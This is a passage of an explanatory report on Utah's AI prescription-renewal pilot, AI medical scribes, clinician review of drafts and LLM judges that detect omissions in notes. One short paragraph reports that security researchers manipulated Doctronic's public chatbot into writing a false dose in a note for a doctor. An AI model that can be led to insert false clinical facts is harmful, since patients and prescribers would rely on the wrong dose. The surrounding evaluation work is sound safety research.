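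The state has also made stage one longer. Under the original terms, the whole system could advance to stage two after 250 cases. Now each group of medications advances separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group. This is an improvement because 250 cases across 192 drugs average 1.3 per drug, and some drugs might have reached stage two with no reviewed cases.

How much this helps depends on how the drugs are grouped. The agreement's drug list has nine classes, and if these are the groups, stage one would require 2,250 reviewed renewals in total. But the class for inflammation and pain includes both loratadine, an over-the-counter hay fever tablet, and prednisone, a steroid that can raise blood sugar and thin the bones. Prednisone could then move to stage two largely because loratadine renewals had gone smoothly.

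The FAQ also says that an AI tool ordinarily has to reach "a numeric agreement rate" with reviewing clinicians before it advances. Doctronic's agreement lists the rates to measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI and how many requests the AI approves, but sets no passing score for any of them, so outsiders can't tell from the agreement which results would keep the system from advancing.

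### What 250 clean cases would prove

Suppose doctors reviewed 250 renewals and found no errors. The true error rate could still be well above zero, because a system that makes occasional mistakes can get through 250 cases by luck. If each renewal has the same probability *p* of being wrong, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)²⁵⁰. The highest rate compatible with a clean run, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

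(1 − p)²⁵⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 0.012

A first stage with no errors would rule out error rates above about 1.2%, or 12 wrong renewals per thousand. This estimate uses the rule of three, which divides three by the number of cases (3/250 = 1.2%). If stage two also had no errors, the limit would fall to 3/1,250, or 0.24%.

The calculation assumes that doctors recognise every error they see. Reviewers tend to trust a draft that looks finished, and if they noticed only half of the errors, finding none would still be compatible with an error rate of about 2.4%. The calculation also assumes that later patients resemble the early ones, which may not be true if people with simple needs were the first to try the service.

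Rare dangers are even harder to find. If one renewal in a thousand involved a serious drug interaction that the system missed, 250 cases would have only a 22% chance of including one. Stage three would not solve this problem. With 1,000 renewals a month and an error rate of 1%, doctors would review 50 to 100 renewals and have a 39% to 63% chance of seeing any of that month's ten or so errors. Monthly samples would show if the system had become much worse, but they would miss most individual mistakes.

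### The first five months

Utah's commerce department has released results for the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* sums them up in its title. The main figures are:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Cases in which the AI recommended renewal | 72% |
| First reviewing doctor agreed with the AI | 91% |
| At least one of two reviewing doctors agreed | 97% |
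| Clinical escalations that reviewers judged appropriate | 69% |

Doctronic supplied the data and its own physicians did the reviewing, though Fierce Healthcare reports that an independent review had begun by August.

The 97% is a generous measure because a second doctor's opinion can raise it but never lower it. Two doctors who each independently agreed with only 83% of the AI's decisions would produce the same score (1 − 0.17² = 0.97). In the Utah data, the first doctor disagreed with the AI in 9% of cases, and the second agreed with the AI in about two thirds of those. Some of these disagreements may well have reflected personal preference, since doctors also differ with each other over renewals, but the more cautious doctor may have been right. The first doctor's 91% agreement rate is the better guide to how often a single reviewer would have let the AI's decision stand.

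Reviewers thought about three in ten of the clinical escalations were unnecessary. Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, told Perrone that the system had been too cautious and often passed uncontroversial decisions to doctors. Unnecessary escalations take up doctors' time, but they are safer than missed ones, which can harm patients. Because of them, the system saves less work than one would expect from its approval rate. If the state or the company loosens the escalation rules to save more work, the agreement rates measured on the cautious version will no longer apply.

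### The figures to September

Less favorable figures came out later, on 22 October 2026, when the public radio station KUER published data that Doctronic had reported to the state and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), an essay by Azra Bihorac, gives the main numbers. Patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, there were safety concerns and both doctors disagreed with the AI.

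The AI therefore completed about a quarter of requests at most, which seems inconsistent with the 72% renewal rate in the earlier data. The two figures probably have different denominators. The 72% may count only requests that reached a decision, excluding those from people who gave up, failed the identity check or asked for a drug that isn't on the list. To judge whether the service improves access, a state needs both figures and an account of what happened to the other 1,700 or so requests.

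If the 13 disputed renewals were among the fewer than 600 that the AI completed, they are slightly more than 2% of that total. This is close to the 3% of cases in the five-month data in which neither doctor agreed with the AI. Both figures are higher than 1.2%, and 250 renewals without an error would have ruled out error rates above that level. Stage one has therefore not been error-free, as judged by two doctors.

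About three months into the pilot, Doctronic had graded the disagreements so far as carrying no risk, minor risk or "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic has continued to say there have been no adverse events. But in stage one a doctor can stop a bad renewal before the patient gets the drug, so the absence of harm reflects the AI and the doctors together and can't show how the AI would do alone.

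The AI office promises in its FAQ to verify key figures "rather than accepting them". According to Nonalgorithmic, that work is only now under way, and ten volunteer clinicians are doing it instead of an official auditor. Their findings will be more useful than Doctronic's own agreement rates, particularly if they also review renewals that the company's doctors approved without comment.

The status page also mentions an outside security report that found possible weaknesses when people deliberately try to mislead the system. The office concluded that the pilot's safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely. Separately, security researchers got Doctronic's public chatbot to put a false dose in a note for a doctor. The reply was that the pilot used a different system.

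### Is a renewal a clinical decision?

The doctors who advise Utah on medical licensing learned about the pilot after it had started. On 20 April 2026, eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the AI office to recommend suspending it immediately. They argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient for side effects, new interactions and a need to change the dose. A patient who keeps renewing without this reassessment may stay on an outdated treatment "for months or years". Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the board, told Perrone that blood thinners, for example, can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

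The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce said that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, that the AI had to ask about the things the board had listed, and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. It offered to share data with the board and consult it about future pilots. The board has since set up a working group that meets regularly with the AI office.

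Review by a doctor is a good reason not to suspend stage one, but it doesn't answer the board's objection to later stages, when the drug would go out before the review. The board, however, weakens its position by comparing the AI with a careful reassessment that patients often don't get. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy argues in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that clinicians commonly approve refills from a queue with little individual review, though it concedes that precise national data are limited. A fair test would have doctors review ordinary renewals by the same method as the AI's renewals and count how often they disagreed with each kind.

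In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, wrote to the board to support strong safeguards. It urged the board to press for continued physician oversight and for any AI used in care to meet established medical standards.

Another critic, Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026), he called the pilot a "flawed regulatory playbook." The state instead had a study by the company's scientists of 500 urgent-care video consultations, in which the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that these results impressed the commerce department. They are weak evidence about renewals, where the diagnosis is already known and the danger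 comes from what has changed since.

Doctronic argues that its service can prevent the harm patients suffer when they run out of medicine. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take prescribed drugs causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. The AI office cites the same number more cautiously, as an estimate of deaths associated with missed medication. People miss doses for many reasons, including cost, side effects and forgetting, and faster renewals help only those who miss doses because of difficulty renewing. The state acknowledged on its status page that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

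### Records and blood tests the system may not see

The most specific dispute is about the information available to the AI. Surescripts can show that Ruth's pharmacy has been dispensing amlodipine, but it doesn't reliably show her blood pressure at her last appointment, her kidney function, or a note saying her doctor decided to stop the drug. The chatbot can ask Ruth about all of these, but she may not remember a test result or know that it was abnormal. Jaiswal and colleagues wrote in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," as quoted by Nonalgorithmic.

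In its memorandum of 6 May, the AI office set out three options for addressing the problem. It could require Doctronic to retrieve the patient's medical record or arrange a free video visit before renewing a prescription, have Doctronic recommend those steps and record the reasons of patients who declined, or leave the pilot unchanged. The office chose the second option. It argued that a strict requirement would add only a little safety, that the pilot would produce useful data, and that many ordinary renewals rest on no better information. For example, a Utah pharmacist can already give an emergency refill based on the pharmacy's own records. The office also noted that a strict requirement could limit access for people without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate.

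The memorandum itself contains much of the case against this choice. It acknowledges that missing information matters most in long-term illness, and that a pharmacist or an emergency doctor sees the patient in person, which partly makes up for gaps in the records. Its argument that the remaining risk is modest relies on the drug list, which it describes as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

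The list doesn't support that. It includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, and the heart failure drug sacubitril-valsartan, and Nonalgorithmic points out that both need blood tests for safe use. The memorandum's first section describes kidney tests as relevant to metformin, which is also listed. Its last section proposes that patients on three listed blood thinners, apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, have current laboratory results on file before a release, and that patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone have a blood test within 30 days of their first refill.

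Those proposals are stronger than the general policy. For the blood-thinning drugs, the chatbot would also have to ask about signs of bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations, and any yes would send the case to a doctor. The patient would get 30 days' supply at first, see a doctor at around day 90, and have a doctor's review twice a year after that. The office therefore accepted that the patient's answers are not enough for these drugs. It would be more consistent to apply the same rule to every listed drug whose safe use depends on a blood test, and to let people renew antihistamines and similar drugs without a test.

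### New prescriptions for acne

Two other companies, Legion Health and August AI, have refill pilots in Utah. In October 2026, the state went further and allowed an AI system from Nolla Health to issue first prescriptions for acne. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports both this decision and a pilot for physical therapy after childbirth.

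Nolla's system has to make the diagnosis itself. The AI office's FAQ limits it to mild cases and a pre-approved list of topical treatments. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that doctors must review every case for now. According to the FAQ, clinical pilots ordinarily move to lighter monitoring only after the AI has reached the required agreement rate.

This task is harder than Doctronic's because there is no earlier prescription to check the system's answer against. The likely harm is smaller, since the wrong acne cream will usually cause irritation or not work, while a wrongly renewed blood thinner can cause a fatal bleed. A skin condition that only looks like acne is more worrying, because the patient may use the cream for weeks before anyone examines the skin.

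## Clinician review: what it catches and what it costs

In the first stage of Utah's pilot, doctors check every renewal before the patient gets the drug. With an AI scribe, the clinician who held the consultation checks every draft note and order, often between patients or at the end of the day. They have an advantage over any later reader because they heard the conversation. How many errors they catch depends on what they remember, how carefully they check and how much time they have.

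### What the reviewer has to do

Suppose the draft note from Ruth's first visit lists her amlodipine dose as 10 mg when she said 5. Her doctor can correct this alteration by remembering the dose or finding the line of the transcript where she gave it. Now suppose the draft records that she has no back pain, but nobody asked about her back. To recognise this fabrication, the doctor has to be confident that the subject never came up, which means relying on memory or searching the whole transcript.

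When a draft note states a doctor's tentative remark as fact, the error can get past a quick check because the transcript has a matching line. The doctor said that Ruth's illness "looks like" a bladder infection. If the draft calls it a confirmed infection, the doctor will have to check whether the two versions are equally certain, as well as whether they are about the same thing.

To catch an omission, the doctor has to remember something the note leaves out or read the transcript. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (Hossain, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 45 rehabilitation sessions, the average transcript had 2,189 words and the therapist's own note had 163. At 240 words a minute, an ordinary reading speed, the note takes about 40 seconds to read and the transcript about nine minutes. Other notes keep more of the conversation, so the gap is often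 smaller.

A fact can also be missing from its proper place but appear somewhere else, and a doctor who sees it there may not notice the omission. Fox and colleagues mapped 1,791 facts in clinical notes and found that 32% appeared more than once. They found no published figure for how often human reviewers catch this kind of omission.

Much of this work relies on memory, and clinicians don't always sign while the visit is fresh. Frost (2026), in *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI*, reports on a pilot at McLeod Health, a hospital group in the Carolinas. Before getting a scribe, the median clinician there finished 68% of notes on the day of the visit. Afterwards the figure was 70%, so about three in ten notes still waited until at least the next day. No study seems to have directly tested whether clinicians miss more errors when they sign later, but they probably do,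 particularly omissions.

Clinicians who use an AI scribe may also remember less about the patient to check the draft against. Leung (2025) suggests in an editorial, *AI Scribes in Health Care*, that writing a note, though dull, may help a clinician remember the patient. This is speculation, based partly on research into people who used AI to write essays.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. The review's clearest evidence from medicine is an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' trust,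 and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Mammograms are often ambiguous, so a radiologist in doubt has some reason to defer to a second opinion. A clinician reviewing a draft note should be harder to mislead because they heard what the patient said, though they may have forgotten some of it if the visit was a few hours earlier.

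Clinicians have also accepted bad output in ordinary work. *Black Box Warning*, a review written for infectious disease specialists, cites a study of computer readings of heart tracings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. The review also cites a study in which faulty alerts in prescribing software increased prescribing errors overall. An incorrect draft order could plausibly do the same, because it also gives the prescriber a wrong suggestion.

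Fluent writing may make the bias stronger, because a confident sentence can seem better supported than it is. *Augmentation or erosion* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. The errors that clinicians do catch are at least consistent with the idea. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a clinic whose scribe made obvious errors, turning pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into the Dutch word for plant care, and nebivolol, a heart drug, into a statement that the patient reported no fun. The clinic also caught a line advising a heart patient to continue chemotherapy, which was outside the cardiologist's remit.

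Absurd errors like these interrupt the reader, so anecdotes about caught errors will tend to be about them. As speech recognition improves, fewer errors will be absurd, and a larger share of the rest will be ones a reader can miss.

Showing the evidence behind a statement may not stop clinicians from accepting an AI system's errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians could revise their clinical decisions after seeing an AI system's answers with citations. Citations that looked supportive accompanied both physicians' corrections of their own mistakes and their decisions to give up correct answers when the AI was wrong. A link from a note to the transcript should be more useful than a citation to a medical paper, because the clinician can read the patient's words in a few seconds. But the clinician still has to open the link,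 and a note full of links may look verified to someone who opens none of them.

### Experiments on what reviewers miss

The most direct way to measure how well clinicians catch errors is to plant known errors in drafts and count how many they miss. Biro and colleagues did this in a second 2025 study, published in *npj Digital Medicine*, using replies to patients' messages instead of notes. They asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies, four of which contained a serious error.

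According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, the four errors were a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug. Ketoacidosis can kill within days, but only five of the 20 physicians flagged that reply.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that at least 13 physicians missed each of the four errors in AI-generated drafts, and that the average physician missed about two thirds of them. Only one physician corrected all four. Even so, 90% said the drafts were trustworthy and 75% said they were safe to use.

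The two-thirds figure may not apply to scribe notes. The physicians had never met these fictitious patients, and to catch the two most dangerous errors they had to work out a possible diagnosis from a message. A clinician reviewing a note has already examined the patient and decided what is wrong, which should make a false statement easier to notice. But a note may be harder to check, because it can contain dozens of statements about a conversation that is over, while a reply is short and answers a message the physician can quickly reread. The experiment does show that practising doctors, asked to review and edit, can miss serious errors in drafts they consider safe.

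Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught omissions and factual errors at roughly the same rate, about a quarter to a third of each, although omissions are usually considered the hardest errors for a person to find. With only four planted errors, a difference could easily have gone unnoticed. The physicians could also consult the patient's message, whereas a doctor signing a note often has only memory to rely on.

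Clinicians can also miss omissions when they have the source document available. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tested software that marks possible errors in AI-written medical summaries. In a preliminary study, three clinicians did 75 reviews with the source document beside the summary. They found 50.4% of the omissions without the software's marks. With the marks, they found 60.3% themselves and took no longer. Fox and colleagues treat the 50.4% as an optimistic upper limit on what clinicians catch.

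In a study by Shen and colleagues, 12 radiologists looked for missing words in reports. The gaps were detectable from the report itself, which makes the task easier than looking for a missing fact in a note that reads well.

| What clinicians reviewed | Reviewers | Errors to find | Average share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-drafted replies to patients | 20 | Factual errors and omissions | About a third |
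| AI-written summaries, with the source | 3 | Omissions | 50% |
| Radiology reports | 12 | Missing words | 62% |

The radiologists' individual results ranged from 42% to 92%, so a hospital's error rate after review may depend a good deal on who reviews. All the participants knew they were in a study, which may have made them more careful than they would be at the end of a clinic.

No published experiment appears to have planted errors in scribe notes and measured how many remain when clinicians sign them. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run with actors as patients. Each clinician would hold the consultation, receive a draft with a few known errors, and review it immediately or the next morning. Comparing immediate and next-day reviews would also show how delay affects the number of errors clinicians catch.

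### What edits can show

Hospitals can already get cheaper evidence by comparing the AI draft with the signed note. According to *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation*, few researchers have done this with real records. Most earlier studies surveyed clinicians, or scored an AI note's similarity to a reference text without recording the differences.

Vendors can report the percentage of text that clinicians change, as one did for the pilot that Taylor and colleagues studied, but this percentage is a poor measure of safety. In a 300-word note, restoring a missing "no" changes about 0.3% of the text, while rewriting a 60-word paragraph for style changes 20%. The clinicians whom Guo and colleagues interviewed described both correcting facts and changing emphasis.

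An edit also doesn't prove that the clinician checked the rest of the draft. In the experiment on patient messages, between 35% and 45% of physicians sent the flawed drafts unedited, but at least 65% missed each error. So for every error, at least a fifth of the physicians edited the draft but left the mistake in. A hospital that treated every edited draft as properly reviewed would have missed these failures.

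### How much time scribes save

Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues (*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, April 2026) followed 8,581 clinicians at five US academic health systems, of whom 1,809 received access to an AI scribe between June 2023 and August 2025. The researchers compared the change in those clinicians' working time with the change among colleagues without a scribe over the same period. This difference-in-differences method removes the effect of anything that altered both groups' work equally.

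For every eight hours of scheduled patient time, clinicians with a scribe spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the record system (95% confidence interval 9.1 to 17.7), a drop of about 3%. Their documentation time fell by 16.0 minutes, or 10%. Time in the record outside scheduled hours fell by 3.1 minutes, which could be due to chance.

Clinicians saved 2.6 minutes more on documentation than they did overall, which suggests that they spent some of that time on other work in the record. Rotenstein and colleagues say this work may have included checking documentation for accuracy, answering patients' messages and dealing with test results. They didn't measure what clinicians did with the time, though, and the two estimates are imprecise enough that the difference may not be real.

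The average includes everyone who had access, whether or not they used it. Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits spent 21.3 fewer minutes in the record, and primary care clinicians spent 25.0 fewer. But clinicians at four of the five sites had chosen to have a scribe, and the heaviest users were probably those it suited best. A hospital that required all its clinicians to use a scribe in half of their visits shouldn't expect each of them to save 21 minutes.

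Randomised trials address this problem by assigning the scribe at random. At the University of Wisconsin, researchers randomly divided 66 clinicians into three waves of 22 and tested Abridge's scribe between August 2024 and March 2025. The UW Health press release *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* reports 30 minutes less documentation per clinician per day but gives no margin of error. One of the trial's leaders calls the data "indisputable", which is too strong for 66 people using one product.

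A three-arm trial by Lukac and colleagues suggests that the time saved depends on the product. It compared two AI scribes with a control group at a single site. According to Rotenstein and colleagues, one scribe reduced documentation time by 9.5% and the other did not reduce it. A hospital therefore can't assume that it will get the saving another hospital measured with a different scribe.

Frost's figures from McLeod Health show how little time clinicians spend on each note. Among 23 clinicians, the median time fell from 2.8 minutes per appointment to 2.0. The pilot had no control group, and the health system had picked clinicians who were already efficient at documentation, so the drop may be a different size elsewhere. But in those two minutes, clinicians had to read the draft, correct it and add whatever was missing. In the Fox census, an outside clinician took up to 90 seconds to judge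 a single suspected error, with the relevant quotation supplied.

*Beyond Time Saved* cites a meta-analysis of 23 studies, which pooled data on documentation workload from 14 of them. The workload fell by 0.71 standard deviations, a moderate effect, but results varied considerably and the studies were generally of low quality. Scribes probably save time on average, though the saving may be close to zero for some products and some clinicians.

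### Burnout

The reported effects on burnout are larger than the time savings would suggest. *Large Language Models in Surgery* describes a multicentre study by Olson and colleagues in which the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% within 30 days of getting a scribe. The mental effort of writing notes fell by 2.64 points on a ten-point scale. Any new tool can raise morale for a month, but the Wisconsin trial also found lower burnout scores, a clinically meaningful difference according to the press release. Clinicians in both studies knew whether they had a scribe and reported their own burnout.

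Rotenstein and colleagues did not measure burnout. Their senior author, Rebecca Mishuris, says in RheumNow's *Modest Benefits with AI Scribes on EHR Documentation* (2026) that the time savings are "unlikely to fully account for changes in burnout". Clinicians may also value looking at the patient instead of the keyboard, or not having to write the note from scratch.

This complicates the case for more thorough review. If the relief comes from having less to hold in mind, then asking clinicians to reconstruct the conversation and compare it with the draft could remove some of the benefit, even if the extra checking took little time. If it comes mostly from eye contact during the visit, more checking afterwards would remove less of the benefit. None of these studies separated these two sources of relief.

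### Thirty-nine seconds a visit

The time saving sets a limit on how much extra checking a hospital can ask for before the scribe stops saving time. With 13 minutes saved in a day of 20 visits:

13 × 60 / 20 = 39 seconds per visit

The 20 visits are an assumption about a busy clinic. The clinicians in the five-centre study averaged about 20 visits a week, but many academic doctors see patients for only part of the week, and the 13 minutes refers to eight hours of scheduled appointments. With 12 longer visits in those eight hours, the saving would be 65 seconds each. It also depends on which estimate one uses:

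| Estimate of the saving | Minutes a day | Seconds per visit, at 20 visits |
|---|---|---|
| All clinicians with access, time in the record | 13 | 39 |
| Those using the scribe in at least half of visits | 21.3 | 64 |
| Primary care clinicians | 25.0 | 75 |
| Wisconsin trial, documentation time only | 30 | 90 |

These seconds are in addition to the time clinicians already spend reading and correcting drafts. The record system logs that time, so the measured saving of 13 minutes already accounts for it. If clinicians currently skim their drafts, they saved some of those 13 minutes by not checking thoroughly.

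If opening and reading a linked transcript line takes ten seconds, a doctor could verify three statements, perhaps the drug, the dose and the allergies, within the 39 seconds the tool saves per visit. A fourth would use up the saving. Reading a nine-minute transcript after every visit would take three hours a day, while the tool saves 13 minutes a day. Even one full comparison a day, as a spot check, would use most of that saving.

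A hospital might reasonably accept this, because a scribe that saved no time could still be worth having if clinicians were less exhausted and the notes were better. But hospitals often justify the purchase by the time it frees, and some of that time goes to seeing more patients. In the five-centre study, clinicians with a scribe delivered about half a visit more per week. At McLeod Health, leaders asked that any time saved go towards reducing after-hours work, but visits by established patients still rose by 8.5%. Frost had no control group, so the rise could be seasonal. Each added visit also produces another draft to review.

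### Is sign-off an adequate safeguard?

One reason for sign-off is that the clinician is the only person, apart from the patient and anyone with them, who knows what happened in the room. Clinicians can find errors when they look for them. The physicians in Taylor's pilot found errors in about a third of the drafts they assessed. Clinicians can also judge which omissions matter for this patient, which is difficult to specify in advance. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* states the usual principle, that the clinician "remains fully responsible for what is signed".

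Critics can accept all of this and still object that sign-off makes clinicians responsible for the note without giving them enough time to check it. The physicians in Taylor's pilot were volunteers filling in a survey about errors. A doctor reviewing a note while a patient waits has a different task, which their employer may have bought the scribe to shorten. Deciding who is legally liable for an error does not settle whether anyone had a realistic chance of catching it.

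In the Fox census, about 31% of notes had an error that was hard to dispute, or about six notes in a day of 20 visits. If each had one error and clinicians caught a third of them, as in the experiment on patient messages, four flawed notes a day would enter the record. If they caught half, three would. Even at the radiologists' 62%, the highest average in these experiments, about two would. This is a rough calculation that combines different kinds of document, and many of the errors would never hurt anyone.

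Better products would reduce the number of errors, though perhaps by less than hoped. Biro and colleagues, quoted in Medical Economics, suggest that reviewers become complacent as products become more reliable, because they look less closely after seeing one good draft after another. If a scribe made half as many errors but clinicians caught a smaller share of them, the number left in the record would fall by less than half.

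Reliance on clinician sign-off can also influence which product a hospital buys. At McLeod Health, 25 evaluators ranked notes from simulated visits without knowing which vendor produced them. The vendor ranked first for note quality lost in the next round to the runner-up, which offered more functions and worked better with the record system. The choice may well have been sensible, since the runner-up's notes also ranked well. But clinicians have to correct any shortfall in note quality that the buyer accepts in exchange for extra functions.

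Defenders of AI scribes reply that clinicians' unaided notes also contain errors and many omissions, and are often written late and from memory. This is a good argument against demanding a perfect draft, and it may justify using a scribe if the signed notes are no worse than before, but it doesn't show that review works. A clinician who signs a draft may never have considered what it leaves out, a decision they would have made when writing the note themselves. The right comparison is between signed AI notes and signed unaided notes from similar visits.

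Until someone makes that comparison, sign-off should be assumed to catch some errors, but an unknown share of them. It probably catches nonsense more reliably than plausible errors, and works better on the day of the visit than a day later. A clinician with two minutes per note can't realistically follow a general instruction to check everything. Hospitals could make sign-off more effective by telling clinicians which few items to verify every time, starting with drugs, doses and allergies, and by scheduling time for these checks.

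## Automated checking of notes

Software can compare every draft note with its whole transcript, which no clinician has time to do. The usual tool is an LLM judge, a language model given the transcript and the note and told to report errors. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of the research, judges approximate experts' ratings of free text in far less time and at far lower cost. The review recommends using them for routine assessment and sending uncertain or high-stakes cases to people. This approach depends on the judge detecting possible errors, and judges are much worse at detecting omissions than fabrications or alterations.

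### Why missing facts are harder to check

Omissions are harder for an automated judge to find than false statements, as they are for a clinician. The judge can check a statement in the note against the transcript, but to find an omission it has to work out what the note should have included.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler version of this task. The researchers gave 14 models a poem, a list of numbers or a set of code changes, plus a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The best model had an average F1 of 71.2 out of 100. When the researchers inserted lines into poems instead, the three models they tested scored about 99. All these models are now obsolete, but the explanation may still apply. A language model weighs pieces of text against each other, and a deleted line leaves nothing to weigh. Scores rose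 by 35.7% on average when the researchers put a marker wherever a line was missing.

Markers can't help find omissions in a real note, because whoever placed them would already have to know what was missing. Omissions are also harder to find there, because a good note is supposed to leave out most of the conversation.

### Building notes with one known error

In the companion paper to their census of three products, Fox and colleagues measured how well judges find omissions in notes. They needed pairs of notes that differed by exactly one error. They could not use clinicians' notes as the error-free versions because those notes also differed from their transcripts.

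The researchers started with 117 consultations, all simulated or written for research. A model listed the facts established in each transcript, without seeing any note. Other model calls then checked the list for facts that were unsupported, trivial or missing, and for anything that could not have come from the transcript. The model found 646 of the 650 facts in consultations where people had already written the facts down.

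Fox and colleagues used each list to correct and complete a reference note, then made copies with one error each. In 298 of the 500 pairs, the copy lacks a fact, and in the other 202 it contains an added or altered statement.

Removing a fact completely from a note was difficult because notes repeat information. A panel of models accepted only 71 of 126 attempts. In most of the others, the note still contained the fact or no longer read naturally. Fox and colleagues discarded the rejected attempts and also built pairs in which they deliberately left a fragment or a full restatement of the fact.

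### Close to chance on omissions

They tested eight judges, all using the same model from the GPT family. The judges differed in whether they had to check only that the note's content was supported or also that nothing important was missing, whether they answered yes or no or gave a score from 0 to 10, and whether they answered once or eight times. The main measure was paired discrimination:

Paired discrimination = (W + T/2) / N

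N is the number of pairs, W is the number in which the judge rates the flawed note below the clean one, and T is the number of ties. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| What the judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Added or altered content | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 |
| Support only | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 |
| Support only | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 |
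| Support only | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 |
| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 |
| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 |

The scores range from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Even these low scores overstate how well the judges would work in a hospital, which has no clean copy to compare a note with. When given single notes, the best judge in the table flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of clean notes, a difference that could be due to chance. The yes/no judges that checked completeness flagged about 41% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the clean notes.

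The results for altered content have some outside support, because the best judge scored 0.827 on clinical texts in which physicians had labelled the errors. No comparable test exists for omissions, so those results depend on Fox and colleagues' own lists of what a note should contain.

### Remedies that did not work

Telling the judge to check for completeness made it flag more notes, both with and without omissions. Having it give a score instead of a yes or no answer, and asking it eight times, helped only a little. Together, the three changes raised paired discrimination on omissions from 0.500 to 0.634.

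Rewording the automated judge's instructions improved detection in one case, but false alarms remained too high. Composo, the company where Fox and colleagues work, uses a judge whose instructions include the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line did not help. Explicitly telling the judge to report omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6% of flawed notes without adding false alarms. However, the judge already flagged 12.1% of clean notes, above the 10% limit the researchers set for practical use.

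A program called GEPA also rewrote the judge's instructions by trial and error. In one search, the winning version scored 5.2 points higher than the original on paired discrimination in the 20 consultations used to choose it, but 2.3 points lower on 47 new ones. A hospital that tuned a judge on a few dozen notes could easily end up with instructions that do worse on new notes.

The winning instructions from an earlier search contained a more useful idea, which was to have the judge list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. This helped little at the time because the judges had to answer briefly and without extended reasoning.

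### Checking one fact at a time

In the method that helped, the software lists the facts established in the transcript and checks whether Ruth's note contains each one, rather than asking generally whether anything is missing. A fact such as "Ruth has no fever" gives the model something specific to look for.

Fox and colleagues built a multi-step version:

1. A model lists the clinically important facts from the transcript, without seeing the note.
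2. A second step removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity.
3. The judge decides whether each fact is fully present, partly present or absent.
4. The software flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

Most of the improvement came from asking for a separate verdict on each fact. On a set of 151 pairs, an ordinary judge scored 0.570 on omissions. Giving it the list but still asking for one overall score raised this to 0.634, while a simpler version of the multi-step method that asked for separate verdicts reached 0.786. Extended reasoning helped less than separate verdicts, raising the ordinary judge's score to 0.670, or 0.699 with the list.

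The final rule matters because a single missing fact barely changes the average. With about 38 facts to check, one omission lowers the share of facts present by less than three percentage points. On average, clean notes contained 95.3% of the facts and flawed notes contained 92.9%. At the same false-alarm rate, the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% of flawed notes, while a threshold on the average caught 7.6%.

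The single-call version uses the instructions from GEPA's earlier search, this time with room for the model to reason. It flags any note that scores below 10 out of 10 in at least two of three runs. On the full set of pairs, the two versions compare as follows:

| | Multi-step | Single-call |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed notes detected | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Clean notes wrongly flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Notes missing a critical fact detected | 39.7% | 58.9% |
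| What a flag contains | The missing fact, its severity and a quotation | A score |
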